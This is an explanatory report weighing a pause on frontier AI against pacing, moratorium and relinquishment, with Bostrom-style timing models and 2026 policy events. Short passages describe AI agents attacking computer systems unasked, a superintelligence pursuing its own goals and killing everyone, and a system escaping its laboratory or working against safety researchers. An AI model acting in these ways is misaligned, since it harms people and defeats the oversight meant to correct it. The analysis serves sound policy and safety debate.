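# How pausing frontier AI ranks under survival, flourishing and fairness standards

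## What a pause would be, and the standards it is judged by

A pause on frontier AI is a temporary halt to developing more capable AI systems, during which people keep using existing ones. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the training and research used to build more capable ones. In late 2026, this includes Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, and above all those companies' work on successors. It does not include a hospital's software for reading scans or a bank's fraud detector.

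Most calls for a pause come from a fear of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Developers cannot yet guarantee alignment, meaning that an AI system reliably pursues what its designers or users intend, and a misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone. Opponents argue that a pause would delay medical and economic benefits and that rivals might not stop. Much of this dispute is about facts, but two people who agreed on every fact could still disagree about a pause if one cared most about humanity's survival and the other about treating a parent's cancer.

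### Five options

People use "pause" for anything from a few weeks' delay at one company to a worldwide ban, so it helps to distinguish five policies.

Under no slowdown, each company trains and releases new systems as fast as its money, its chips and its own caution allow. This is roughly the position of the Trump administration. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump vowed in September 2026 not to "stifle" the technology. The vice president spoke the same day in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). A country that chooses no slowdown can still do a good deal of safety work, but it has no arrangement for holding capabilities back while that work catches up.

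Pacing means slowing frontier progress without halting it, and during 2026 the idea gained open support inside the industry. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warns that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, it asks the US government to back an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing. These tools would make slowing down an option, and the statement leaves open when anyone should use it.

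Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signatories, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they could check whether the companies keep their safety commitments. Second, companies in democracies would agree, with government help, on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as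 far as they can verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for legislation in November. It has five principles, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises and which would bind only companies at or near the frontier:

1. A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or starts using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
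2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models, and the government can block a release or an internal training run.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access.
4. After training a significantly more capable model, a company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. A government agency could lengthen the wait.
5. Past certain capability thresholds, a company may not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security have improved to match.

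The waiting period and the thresholds are the parts that directly affect speed. A waiting period runs out, but a threshold stays in force until somebody produces the matching safety gains, and if nobody does, the company stops there. Pacing of this kind could therefore become close to a moratorium, even though Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The company has meanwhile begun a small version of the scheme on its own. Parekh reports that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, and that it has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

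The third option is a full halt lasting a year or two. Its best-known precursor is the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published in March 2023. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not stop, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The laboratories continued, and no government imposed one.

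Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of the day could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn much more from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is a fair point about the value of time, but it does little to favour pacing over a pause, because researchers could also study today's models during a full halt. Amodei's case against halting therefore has to depend mainly on his arguments about rivals and benefits.

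A conditional moratorium has no end date. It lasts until stated conditions hold, however long that takes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave the starkest argument for one in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They hold that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Their colleagues Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted the treaty that would follow from taking this seriously. The United States and China would lead a coalition with the following rules:

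- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility.
- Research that advances towards superintelligence, or that would make cheating easier to hide, is illegal.

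The treaty would set a low limit on training, about a quarter of the computation used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. People could still use existing systems, and the halt would end once developers could proceed safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would mean forgoing useful capabilities, giving up the American lead and opening some routes to authoritarian abuse. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist.

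Safety need not be the only condition for lifting a pause. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Under the second condition, a government could have to keep the ban because its citizens opposed lifting it, even after the safety condition was met.

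The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combines a pause with a moratorium. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it can without China overtaking. Lifland's underlying disagreement with Amodei is about how long alignment will take. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years. The American lead over China is nowhere near that long, so a domestic slowdown would use up the lead before the work was done.

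Permanent relinquishment means never building AI above some level of capability. The computer scientist Bill Joy argued for relinquishment in a well-known 2000 essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which proposed giving up certain lines of research in robotics, genetics and nanotechnology. The treaty, the 2025 statement and the AI Futures Project all stop short of this, since each leaves a way for development to resume. Relinquishment still belongs in the comparison because a moratorium whose conditions are never met has the same effect, even if its drafters didn't intend it.

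### Where law and government stand

No federal law in the United States requires an AI developer to slow down. The nearest thing to a national policy is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The Accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may advance, so a company can comply without slowing down. Basu noted that Amodei, who signed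 the Accord, told reporters it was only "a start".

Congress may want stricter rules. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, reports that one of the two contenders to lead them in the Senate wants mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies, and liability for the risks they create. Senator Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, urged both contenders to consider banning recursive self-improvement, which would go beyond Amodei's waiting period, in a letter his office published on 19 November (2026). According to the letter, the party will likely hold at most 56 Senate seats. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes if every senator is present, and McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the administration. A binding slowdown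 before Trump's term ends in January 2029 would therefore need either the president's consent or many Republican votes.

The European Union and California both require developers of the largest models to manage serious risks and report serious incidents, but neither limits how fast AI can advance. Governments have no treaty on superintelligence, though Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

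### Three standards and two views

Ranking the five options takes some idea of what counts as success, and people who argue about a pause often leave theirs unstated.

On the survival standard, the better policy is the one that gives humanity the better chance of lasting, however good or bad the future would otherwise be. A policy that offers a 95% chance of lasting and a modest future therefore ranks higher than one that offers a 90% chance and a splendid future.

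The flourishing standard covers both whether humanity has a future and how good that future is. If humanity lasted a million years under a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow, that future would rank very high on survival but be close to a disaster for flourishing. Less obviously, a safe and decent world that never cured the diseases it could have cured would also be close to a disaster by this standard.

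Fairness is about who benefits, who is harmed, and whether the people exposed to harm have agreed to it. If a two-year pause delayed a cancer treatment by two years, a healthy thirty-year-old would lose very little, but a patient with one year to live would die before the treatment arrived, without having consented to the delay. Defenders of a pause can also object to a lack of consent, since launching superintelligence would expose billions of people to a risk they never accepted.

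Applying any of these standards also requires deciding whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, only benefits and harms to particular people matter, which here means people who already exist. For a couple deciding whether to have a child who would be happy, the child's happiness is no reason on this view to have the child, because nobody misses out if they don't.

The impersonal view also counts the value of future lives that might never exist. Suppose everyone alive chose to have no children and lived a long, contented life. On a person-affecting view, no one is harmed, but on the impersonal view this is an enormous loss because the generations that could have followed would never live.

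Someone with a person-affecting view can still dread extinction, because it would kill about eight billion existing people. The two views differ on how much worse extinction is than those eight billion deaths, and on how bad a long delay would be. People who die of old age during a moratorium never see its benefits. On the person-affecting view nothing makes up for that loss, whereas on the impersonal view later generations can enjoy the same benefits in their place.

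### A shared example

To compare verdicts it helps to hold the facts fixed. Suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that each year of safety work beforehand cuts the risk by a tenth of its current level. After *t* years of work the risk at launch is

0.20 × 0.9^*t*

so it falls to 18% after one year and about 7% after ten. Progress gets slower in absolute terms. The first year of work removes two percentage points of risk, and the tenth removes less than one.

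These numbers are illustrative. The 20% is within the range of estimates some prominent people have given for broader risks. Scher and colleagues cite Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, who in 2023 put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%, and Amodei, who has given 10 to 25% for something going badly wrong on the scale of civilisation. Neither figure is for extinction alone. The yearly cut of a tenth isn't based on any such estimate and is used to keep the arithmetic simple.

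Each option then becomes a launch date:

| Option | Years of safety work before launch | Chance that the launch kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 0 | 20% |
| Pacing | 0.5 | about 19% |
| Pause | 2 | about 16% |
| Conditional moratorium, ending when the risk reaches 1% | about 28 | 1% |
| Permanent relinquishment | no launch | 0% |

The half-year for pacing is a placeholder, since Amodei hopes for a year or two from slowing down and Lifland expects only months from the waiting period. The 1% is one of many possible conditions. The table also assumes that everybody stops, and that safety researchers get as much done during a halt as they would if development continued.

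Judged by the last column alone, a longer wait always looks better and relinquishment looks best, because the column leaves out the possible harms of waiting: the deaths that superintelligence could have prevented, the wars or pandemics that might strike in the meantime, and the loss of whatever value a successful launch would bring. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has built a model of the timing that includes some of these harms, from the standpoint of people already alive.

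## Long-run survival: the case for accepting a long delay

More than twenty years before building that model, Bostrom (2003) asked in *Astronomical Waste* how bad a delay is if future lives count too. The paper begins with a calculation that seems to favor hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, then for every second humanity delays settling the supercluster, it loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

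The size of the future is a reason to advance technology quickly, but Bostrom argues that it is a much stronger reason to advance it safely, because a delay loses only a small part of that future, while extinction loses all of it. He estimates that reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential, by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

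Suppose a successful civilisation would last a billion years, each as valuable as the next. Starting a year late would lose one billionth of the total value, while an extra percentage point of extinction risk would lose 1% of it on average, or ten million years' worth. On these assumptions, a delay of up to ten million years would be worth accepting to reduce the risk by one percentage point. Galaxies last for several billion years, so the true figure is higher still.

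Bostrom points out that people who aren't utilitarians can also accept this. They might value friendship, character or beauty, as long as they add up value across people and don't count it for less because it comes later. If they discounted value by 1% for each year until it arrived, a one-year delay would lose 1% of all later value, and reducing risk by one percentage point would justify only one year of delay instead of ten million. Bostrom thinks the argument still holds with some discounting, but the rate would have to be far below the few per cent a year that economists often use. Utilitarians commonly reject discounting for moral purposes anyway, because a pain is just as bad if it comes later.

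In the shared example, the first year of safety work cuts the chance that a launch kills everyone from 20% to about 18%. At Bostrom's exchange rate, that reduction would justify roughly twenty million years of delay, and it takes only one year. If lost time were the only downside of waiting, the best delay would be about 170 years.

### When to stop waiting

Besides the lost time, a long delay carries the risk that humanity won't survive it. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could strike while researchers are still working on alignment. These are state risks, which come from being in a vulnerable condition and add up for as long as it lasts. Launching superintelligence is mainly a transition risk, which people face once, when moving from one condition to another. For example, living below a weak dam is a state risk, and the chance that the dam bursts while engineers replace it is a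 transition risk. Waiting adds to the state risk, but it can reduce the transition risk if people use the time to prepare.

In 2021 Binder published a model of this trade-off, which *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes as minimalist. The model assumes that a launch either kills everyone or succeeds, and that success ends all other existential risk. The only aim is to make success as likely as possible.

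Let *S* be the chance that humanity survives until the launch, and *A* the chance that the launch is then safe. The overall chance of success is *S* × *A*. Each year of waiting reduces *S* by a fraction *b*, the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than advanced AI (the background risk). Each year of safety work raises *A* by some fraction of its current value. Waiting helps as long as that fraction is larger than *b*, and the best time to launch is when the two are equal.

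To solve the shared example, let the launch risk *r* fall continuously at a rate *k* of 10% a year. (This is very slightly slower than cutting it by a tenth once a year.) The chance of a safe launch is 1 − *r*, and it rises by *kr* a year, so the rule becomes

*kr* / (1 − *r*) = *b*, which gives *r* = *b* / (*b* + *k*)

With a background risk of 0.1% a year, *r* is 0.001 / 0.101, or about 1%. Falling from 20% to 1% at this rate takes ln(20.2) / 0.1, or about 30 years.

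The first year of waiting removes 1.9 percentage points of launch risk and adds about 0.1 points of background risk, so it is an excellent trade. By the thirtieth year both figures are about 0.1 points, and there is nothing more to gain. The options compare as follows:

| Option | Years before launch | Chance of surviving the wait | Chance of a safe launch | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
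| No slowdown | 0 | 100% | 80% | 80.0% |
| Pacing | 0.5 | 99.95% | 81.0% | 80.9% |
| Pause | 2 | 99.8% | 83.6% | 83.5% |
| Conditional moratorium | 30 | 97.0% | 99.0% | 96.1% |
| Permanent relinquishment | never | falls towards 0% | no launch | falls towards 0% |

The exact length of the moratorium matters little. Launching after 20 years gives a 95.4% chance of long-run survival, and launching after 40 gives 95.7%. Even waiting 200 years, at 82%, does slightly better than launching today. On these numbers, someone who cares only about survival should worry much more about launching decades too early than decades too late.

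Permanent relinquishment comes last because the ranking assumes a constant yearly risk, which eventually kills everyone, however small it is. That assumption is pessimistic, since people might make the world safer without superintelligence, for example by getting rid of nuclear weapons or detecting pandemics sooner. If background risk started at 0.1% and shrank by 2% a year, humanity would have about a 95% chance of surviving indefinitely without ever launching superintelligence. Relinquishment would then be nearly as good as the best moratorium and far better than a two-year pause. The survival case against relinquishment therefore depends on whether humanity needs superintelligence to become safe from other risks.

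### How background risk shortens the wait

Nobody knows the background risk with any precision. Natural causes contribute almost nothing to it: Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate of less than one in 870,000 a year. If these were the only other dangers, the rule would recommend waiting nearly a century. Most of the uncertainty is about dangers that people create, and the best wait is very sensitive to them:

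| Background risk per year | Launch when AI risk reaches | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 53 years |
| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years |
| 0.5% | 5% | 14 years |
| 1% | 9% | 8 years |
| 2% | 17% | 2 years |
| 2.5% or more | 20% (today's level) | none |

McAleese (2022) makes the same point more loosely in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* Delay tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is large compared with all the others, and tends to increase it otherwise. McAleese is particularly concerned about synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology, which a safe superintelligence might help to control. If such technologies keep improving during a moratorium on AI, background risk could rise, and the best launch date would be earlier.

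The formula also suggests that governments will be too hasty. A government may face a 1% yearly risk of being destroyed in a war, even if the yearly risk of human extinction is only 0.1%. If it considers only its own survival, it should launch when the AI risk reaches 9%, after about eight years, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait thirty.

AI itself can add to the risk of waiting, since people keep using existing systems during a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) extends Binder's rule to cover this risk. It models 18 months in which AI goes from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan assumes that half of the danger comes from using systems at their current strength and half from the steps to stronger ones. Slowing down prolongs exposure to the systems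 already in use, and it doesn't make the steps less dangerous unless researchers use the time to improve safety.

In Gan's model, a month's pause is worthwhile if the safety knowledge gained prevents more danger later than existing systems cause during that month. Early pauses easily meet this condition, but pauses from about month 16 onward do not, because by then existing systems are very dangerous and little of the danger still lies ahead. A thirty-year moratorium would therefore have to begin before AI becomes too dangerous to leave running, or take the most capable systems out of use.

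### Near-certain doom and one chance in ten

Yudkowsky and Soares, the best-known defenders of a very long delay, think that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, mainly because developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody can choose or reliably check what goals a system ends up with. A superintelligence with its own goals would have little reason to keep people alive and would be able to kill them. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but they couldn't do so here because nobody would survive the first serious one.

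In the model, raising today's launch risk from 20% to 99% lengthens the best wait only from 30 years to 46, because a risk that falls by a tenth each year falls quickly from any level. The speed of safety progress matters much more. If a 99% risk fell by only 1% a year, the best wait would be about 240 years, and it would give humanity a 72% chance of lasting, compared with 1% if AI were launched today.

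If safety never improved, launching immediately would be the best choice in the model, since a 1% chance of survival is better than certain extinction from background risk. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this conclusion because they think safety can improve. Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually, and that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the transition. In their view, if today's researchers can't make a launch much safer, a long delay is useful mainly because it allows time to find people who can.

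Bostrom also mentions writers who would want an indefinite moratorium even if the odds of catastrophe were much lower, and who think it wildly irresponsible to expose the whole species to even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation. Their case is strong on the survival standard. With a launch risk of 10% today and the other numbers unchanged, the best wait is 23 years, and with a risk of 2% it is still seven. The case for a long delay requires only that the risk is well above 1% and that time would reduce it. But the model does not support extending a moratorium once the risk has fallen to about 1%, because further waiting then makes survival less likely.

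### Could faster growth be safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner challenge the idea that slowing technology is the cautious choice. In their basic model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. Total risk is the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the years spent there, added up across levels. If humanity must pass through a stage with a yearly risk of 0.2%, taking fifty years carries a total risk of about 10%, and taking twenty-five carries about 5%. Faster growth brings on the danger sooner but also ends it sooner. If no later stage is safe, a catastrophe is bound to happen eventually, and growing slowly can't prevent it.

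They also give an economic reason to expect a safe stage to come. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk could therefore rise at first and then fall, as some kinds of pollution have done. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

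This is a good argument against halting technology in general, but it is much weaker against halting frontier AI. It is about speeding up or slowing down all technology together, whereas an AI moratorium would let work on vaccines and pandemic detection continue. Even in the 2024 paper, the effect of speed is ambiguous when the danger comes from developing new technology. In the simplest case, where each step carries a fixed risk, speed does not change the total risk. In the shared example, the risk of the step falls while people wait, which favours delay.

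The effects also differ in size. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustrations, with a current risk of 0.1% a year, jumping ten years ahead raises the 65% chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points. In the shared example, a two-year pause raises it by 3.5 points. The models aren't strictly comparable, but growth would be the safer choice only if background risk were much higher or safety work achieved much less.

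Greater wealth may also fail to make the world safer. In an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an early version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, one critic argued that countries develop dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, and may do so however rich they become. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad enough policy could reverse their result. But rivalry also makes a moratorium harder to keep, so the critic's argument supports delay only if governments can agree to stop.

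### A future worth having

Survival has little value if what survives is miserable. Bostrom's 2003 argument assumes that future lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption because a civilisation able to settle other stars could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. That doesn't quite answer the objection, since a civilisation able to treat people or other beings well may not do so. Binder's model does not include futures worse than extinction.

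But a less good future doesn't by itself call for an earlier launch. If the future were half as valuable as Bostrom hoped, early and late launches would both lead to half the value, so the best date would stay the same. The argument fails only if the future is bad on balance, because then there is no reason to want humanity to last.

The best length of wait depends on whether waiting changes what kind of future humanity gets. Bostrom (2026) warns that enforcing a pause could require a strong system of control and push the world towards totalitarianism. If each year of a moratorium carried a 0.4% chance of permanent tyranny, and such a future were worth nothing, the effect would be the same as raising the background risk from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the best wait would fall from thirty years to fourteen. If the extra time made good institutions more likely, the best wait would be longer.

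### People who may never exist

The argument gives great weight to people who will never exist if humanity dies out, and many people doubt that anyone can owe anything to them. Bostrom raised this problem in 2003. If only existing people count, and none of them will live to see the distant future, extinction would take an average of about forty years from each of the six billion people then alive. That would be a terrible disaster, but it would be roughly on the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease, so it would no longer outweigh everything else.

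A long delay can be justified with far fewer future people than the billions of years in Bostrom's exchange rate imply. Suppose humanity will last only another thousand years even if the launch succeeds, and the years before launch count for nothing. Each year of waiting then uses up about a thousandth of the future, in addition to the background risk. The best wait falls from 30 years to 23, or to 29 if humanity has ten thousand years ahead. People who find Bostrom's trillions of lives absurd can therefore still support a moratorium lasting decades if they care about the next few dozen generations.

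Someone who counts only people already alive can still object to a thirty-year delay, even if we assume a smaller future. If superintelligence could greatly extend lives, many of those people could die before benefiting from it.

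## People alive today: the case for waiting only briefly

Counting only people already alive nearly reverses the case for a long delay. Bostrom, whose 2003 paper supplied much of that case, takes this person-affecting view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and finds the best wait is usually a few years at most. He still thinks AI could kill everyone, but the people he is counting will die fairly soon anyway.

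Writers who want a halt often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that a player who puts down the gun is safe, but nobody alive today would be safe just because superintelligence wasn't built. He reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, writing that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, and the rest of us will die within decades.

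He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, facing a small risk of death each day that adds up. The operation could kill the patient, but if it succeeds, the patient will live many more years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on how dangerous the surgery is, how fast the disease is advancing and whether a better surgeon may soon be available.

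### Now or never

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Bostrom assumes people alive today have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). A successful launch would bring medicine that reverses ageing, so everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

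If a launch kills everyone with probability *x*, average life expectancy after launching is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than the 40 years expected without superintelligence as long as *x* is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%. If each year after launch were twice as good as a year now, the two thresholds would rise to 98.6% and 66.7%.

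In the shared example the risk is 20%, so launching today gives an average of 1,120 years of life, compared with 40 for permanent relinquishment. Even if a successful launch added only 20 years, launching would win by 48 years to 40. But this comparison is little help in judging a pause, because it leaves out the option of launching later.

### How long to wait

To find the best date, let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and *m*₁ the rate afterwards. The launch risk *r* and the rate of safety progress *k* are as before. A successful launch gives the average person 1/*m*₁ more years. Waiting one more year then has three effects on that person's life expectancy:

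- Safety work lowers the launch risk by *kr*, which is worth *kr*/*m*₁ years.
- The person gets a year of ordinary life.
- The person may die during the year, with probability *m*₀, and so lose the (1 − *r*)/*m*₁ years that a launch would have offered on average.

Waiting is worthwhile until the loss equals the two gains:

*m*₀(1 − *r*)/*m*₁ = *kr*/*m*₁ + 1, which gives *r* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

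With *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 and *k* = 0.1, people should launch once the risk has fallen from 20% to about 19.4%. The wait is ln(0.20/0.194)/0.1 ≈ 0.3 years, or a little under four months.

The appendix to Bostrom's paper contains the same rule, solved for the launch date. His table gives 8.1 months for a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, because he cuts the risk by a tenth once a year, which corresponds to *k* = 0.105. This small change in *k* can double the wait because today's risk is already close to the threshold. For the same reason, the exact date hardly matters. Waiting four months instead of launching at once adds less than two months to a life expectancy of 1,120 years. The formula also reproduces the rest of his table except for one apparent misprint. For a 95% risk and 1% progress, he gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives about 31.

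The rule closely resembles the one for long-run survival, *r* = *b*/(*b* + *k*). Since *m*₁ is tiny, the threshold here is close to *m*₀/(*m*₀ + *k*). Replacing humanity's 0.1% yearly chance of dying out with a person's 2.5% yearly chance of dying accounts for nearly all of the difference between thirty years and four months.

The five options compare as follows, with the chance of long-run survival from the previous section alongside:

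| Option | Years before launch | Average remaining life of people now alive | Chance of long-run survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 0 | 1,120 years | 80.0% |
| Pacing | 0.5 | 1,120 years | 80.9% |
| Pause | 2 | 1,116 years | 83.5% |
| Conditional moratorium | 30 | 676 years | 96.1% |
| Permanent relinquishment | never | 40 years | falls towards 0% |

For people alive today, pacing, a two-year pause and no slowdown are almost tied. The moratorium does much worse because, at the death rate Bostrom uses, more than half of them would die before it ended.

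Replacing the figure of 1,400 years with a million would only raise the threshold from 19% to 20%, and launching at once would be best. But if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be about 7% and the best wait would be eleven years. The case for hurrying therefore depends on superintelligence extending lives enormously, not just curing some diseases.

Bostrom finds that the best wait is longest when safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. If the risk is 50% today and safety work cuts it by 1% a year, it is best to launch at once. The best wait is 9.4 years if the work cuts the risk by 10% a year, 3.9 years at 50%, and 1.7 years at 90%. When progress is very slow, waiting achieves little before people die, and when it is very fast, the work is soon done.

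On this view, people who share Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism would still want a substantial delay. With a 99% risk and 10% safety progress, the best wait is about 16 years, compared with 46 in the survival model. If safety never improved, a 99% risk would be too high to accept at all.

### Impatience, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom next discounts later years of life by 3% a year. At that rate, the 1,400 years people can expect after launch are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years they can expect without a launch are worth about 18. Launching today then beats never launching only if the risk is below 44%, compared with 97% in the first model.

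He then supposes that life after launch would be twice as good as life now, which makes people more eager to reach it. But with a 3% discount rate and 10% yearly safety progress, even an infinitely good life after launch would not justify launching today at a risk above about 34%, because waiting would still improve people's chances of reaching it.

The last change is that extra years matter less to people who already expect many. Few people would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them on tails. Using estimates from health economics, Bostrom assumes that doubling someone's discounted, quality-adjusted years makes their prospects only about 1.67 times as good. He notes that the economist Charles Jones's models of AI risk are similarly sensitive to diminishing returns.

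In the following table, each row adds one assumption to the row above. Safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year throughout.

| Model | 5% risk today | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With life twice as good after launch | at once | at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
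| With diminishing value of added years | at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

For someone who puts the risk at 20%, the answer ranges from launching at once to waiting two and a half years. The refinements matter less than the starting risk, and people's estimates of that risk vary far more than the columns show.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

All of these models assume that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks progress will probably speed up once researchers have the system they mean to launch. Before then, they have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Afterwards, they can test that system under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety research. He expects this "safety windfall" to fade as they solve the easier problems.

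In his main scenarios, safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years and 25% a year for the next year. The rate then falls to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and finally to 2%. The first 1.3 years would bring a 20% risk down to about 10%. At a steady 10% a year, the same reduction would take more than six years.

If a system capable enough to launch existed today, the best pause would be 3.6 months at a 5% risk, 1.3 years at a 20% risk, and 6.3 years at a risk of 80% or more. Progress slows at each of these points in the scenario, so the advice amounts to waiting until a productive period ends before launching.

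Suppose instead that the system is five years away, and that safety improves by only 5% a year until it arrives. With a 20% risk, the best plan is to get the system as early as possible and pause for 1.3 years before launching it. If developers could get it immediately, they would launch 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means advancing quickly to a system that could be launched, then slowing down before deploying it widely. Hurrying stops being worthwhile only at very high risks. At 99%, the best time to launch is 5.7 years after the system would normally arrive.

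This supports a short pause, but one that starts later than many campaigners want. A halt today would spend the time on weaker systems. The waiting period in Amodei's plan is better timed because it follows the training of a more capable model, but at 60 to 90 days it is much shorter than 1.3 years.

The plan also depends on being able to stop at the right moment. Bostrom points out that the leading developers are only months apart, so a company that pauses alone will soon lose its lead. A system capable enough to launch may also be dangerous before anyone launches it, for instance if it escapes from the laboratory or weaker versions help people make weapons. Bostrom allows for some of this danger by doubling the death rate during the pause, which cuts the best pause from 1.3 years to about six and a half months. But he assumes that safety work carries on as before, and it might not if the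 system were working against the researchers.

The opposite danger is that the AI is never launched. If the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer, they may keep postponing it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps putting off getting into the cold water.

The best pause could also be much longer if medicine learned to slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years at a lower risk of dying than they would now face over ten years. Critics objected that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, and he replied that progress in longevity research has so far been slow. The omission matters because people could keep using existing AI for medical research during a pause, and it might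 be good enough to help.

### Letting tests decide

A fixed launch date makes little sense if researchers can learn how dangerous a system is. In Bostrom's last model, researchers at first know only that the risk is one of seven values between 1% and 99%, all equally likely. They run a test each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing. Repeated failures therefore strongly suggest that the risk is high, though a single pass is only weak evidence that it is low.

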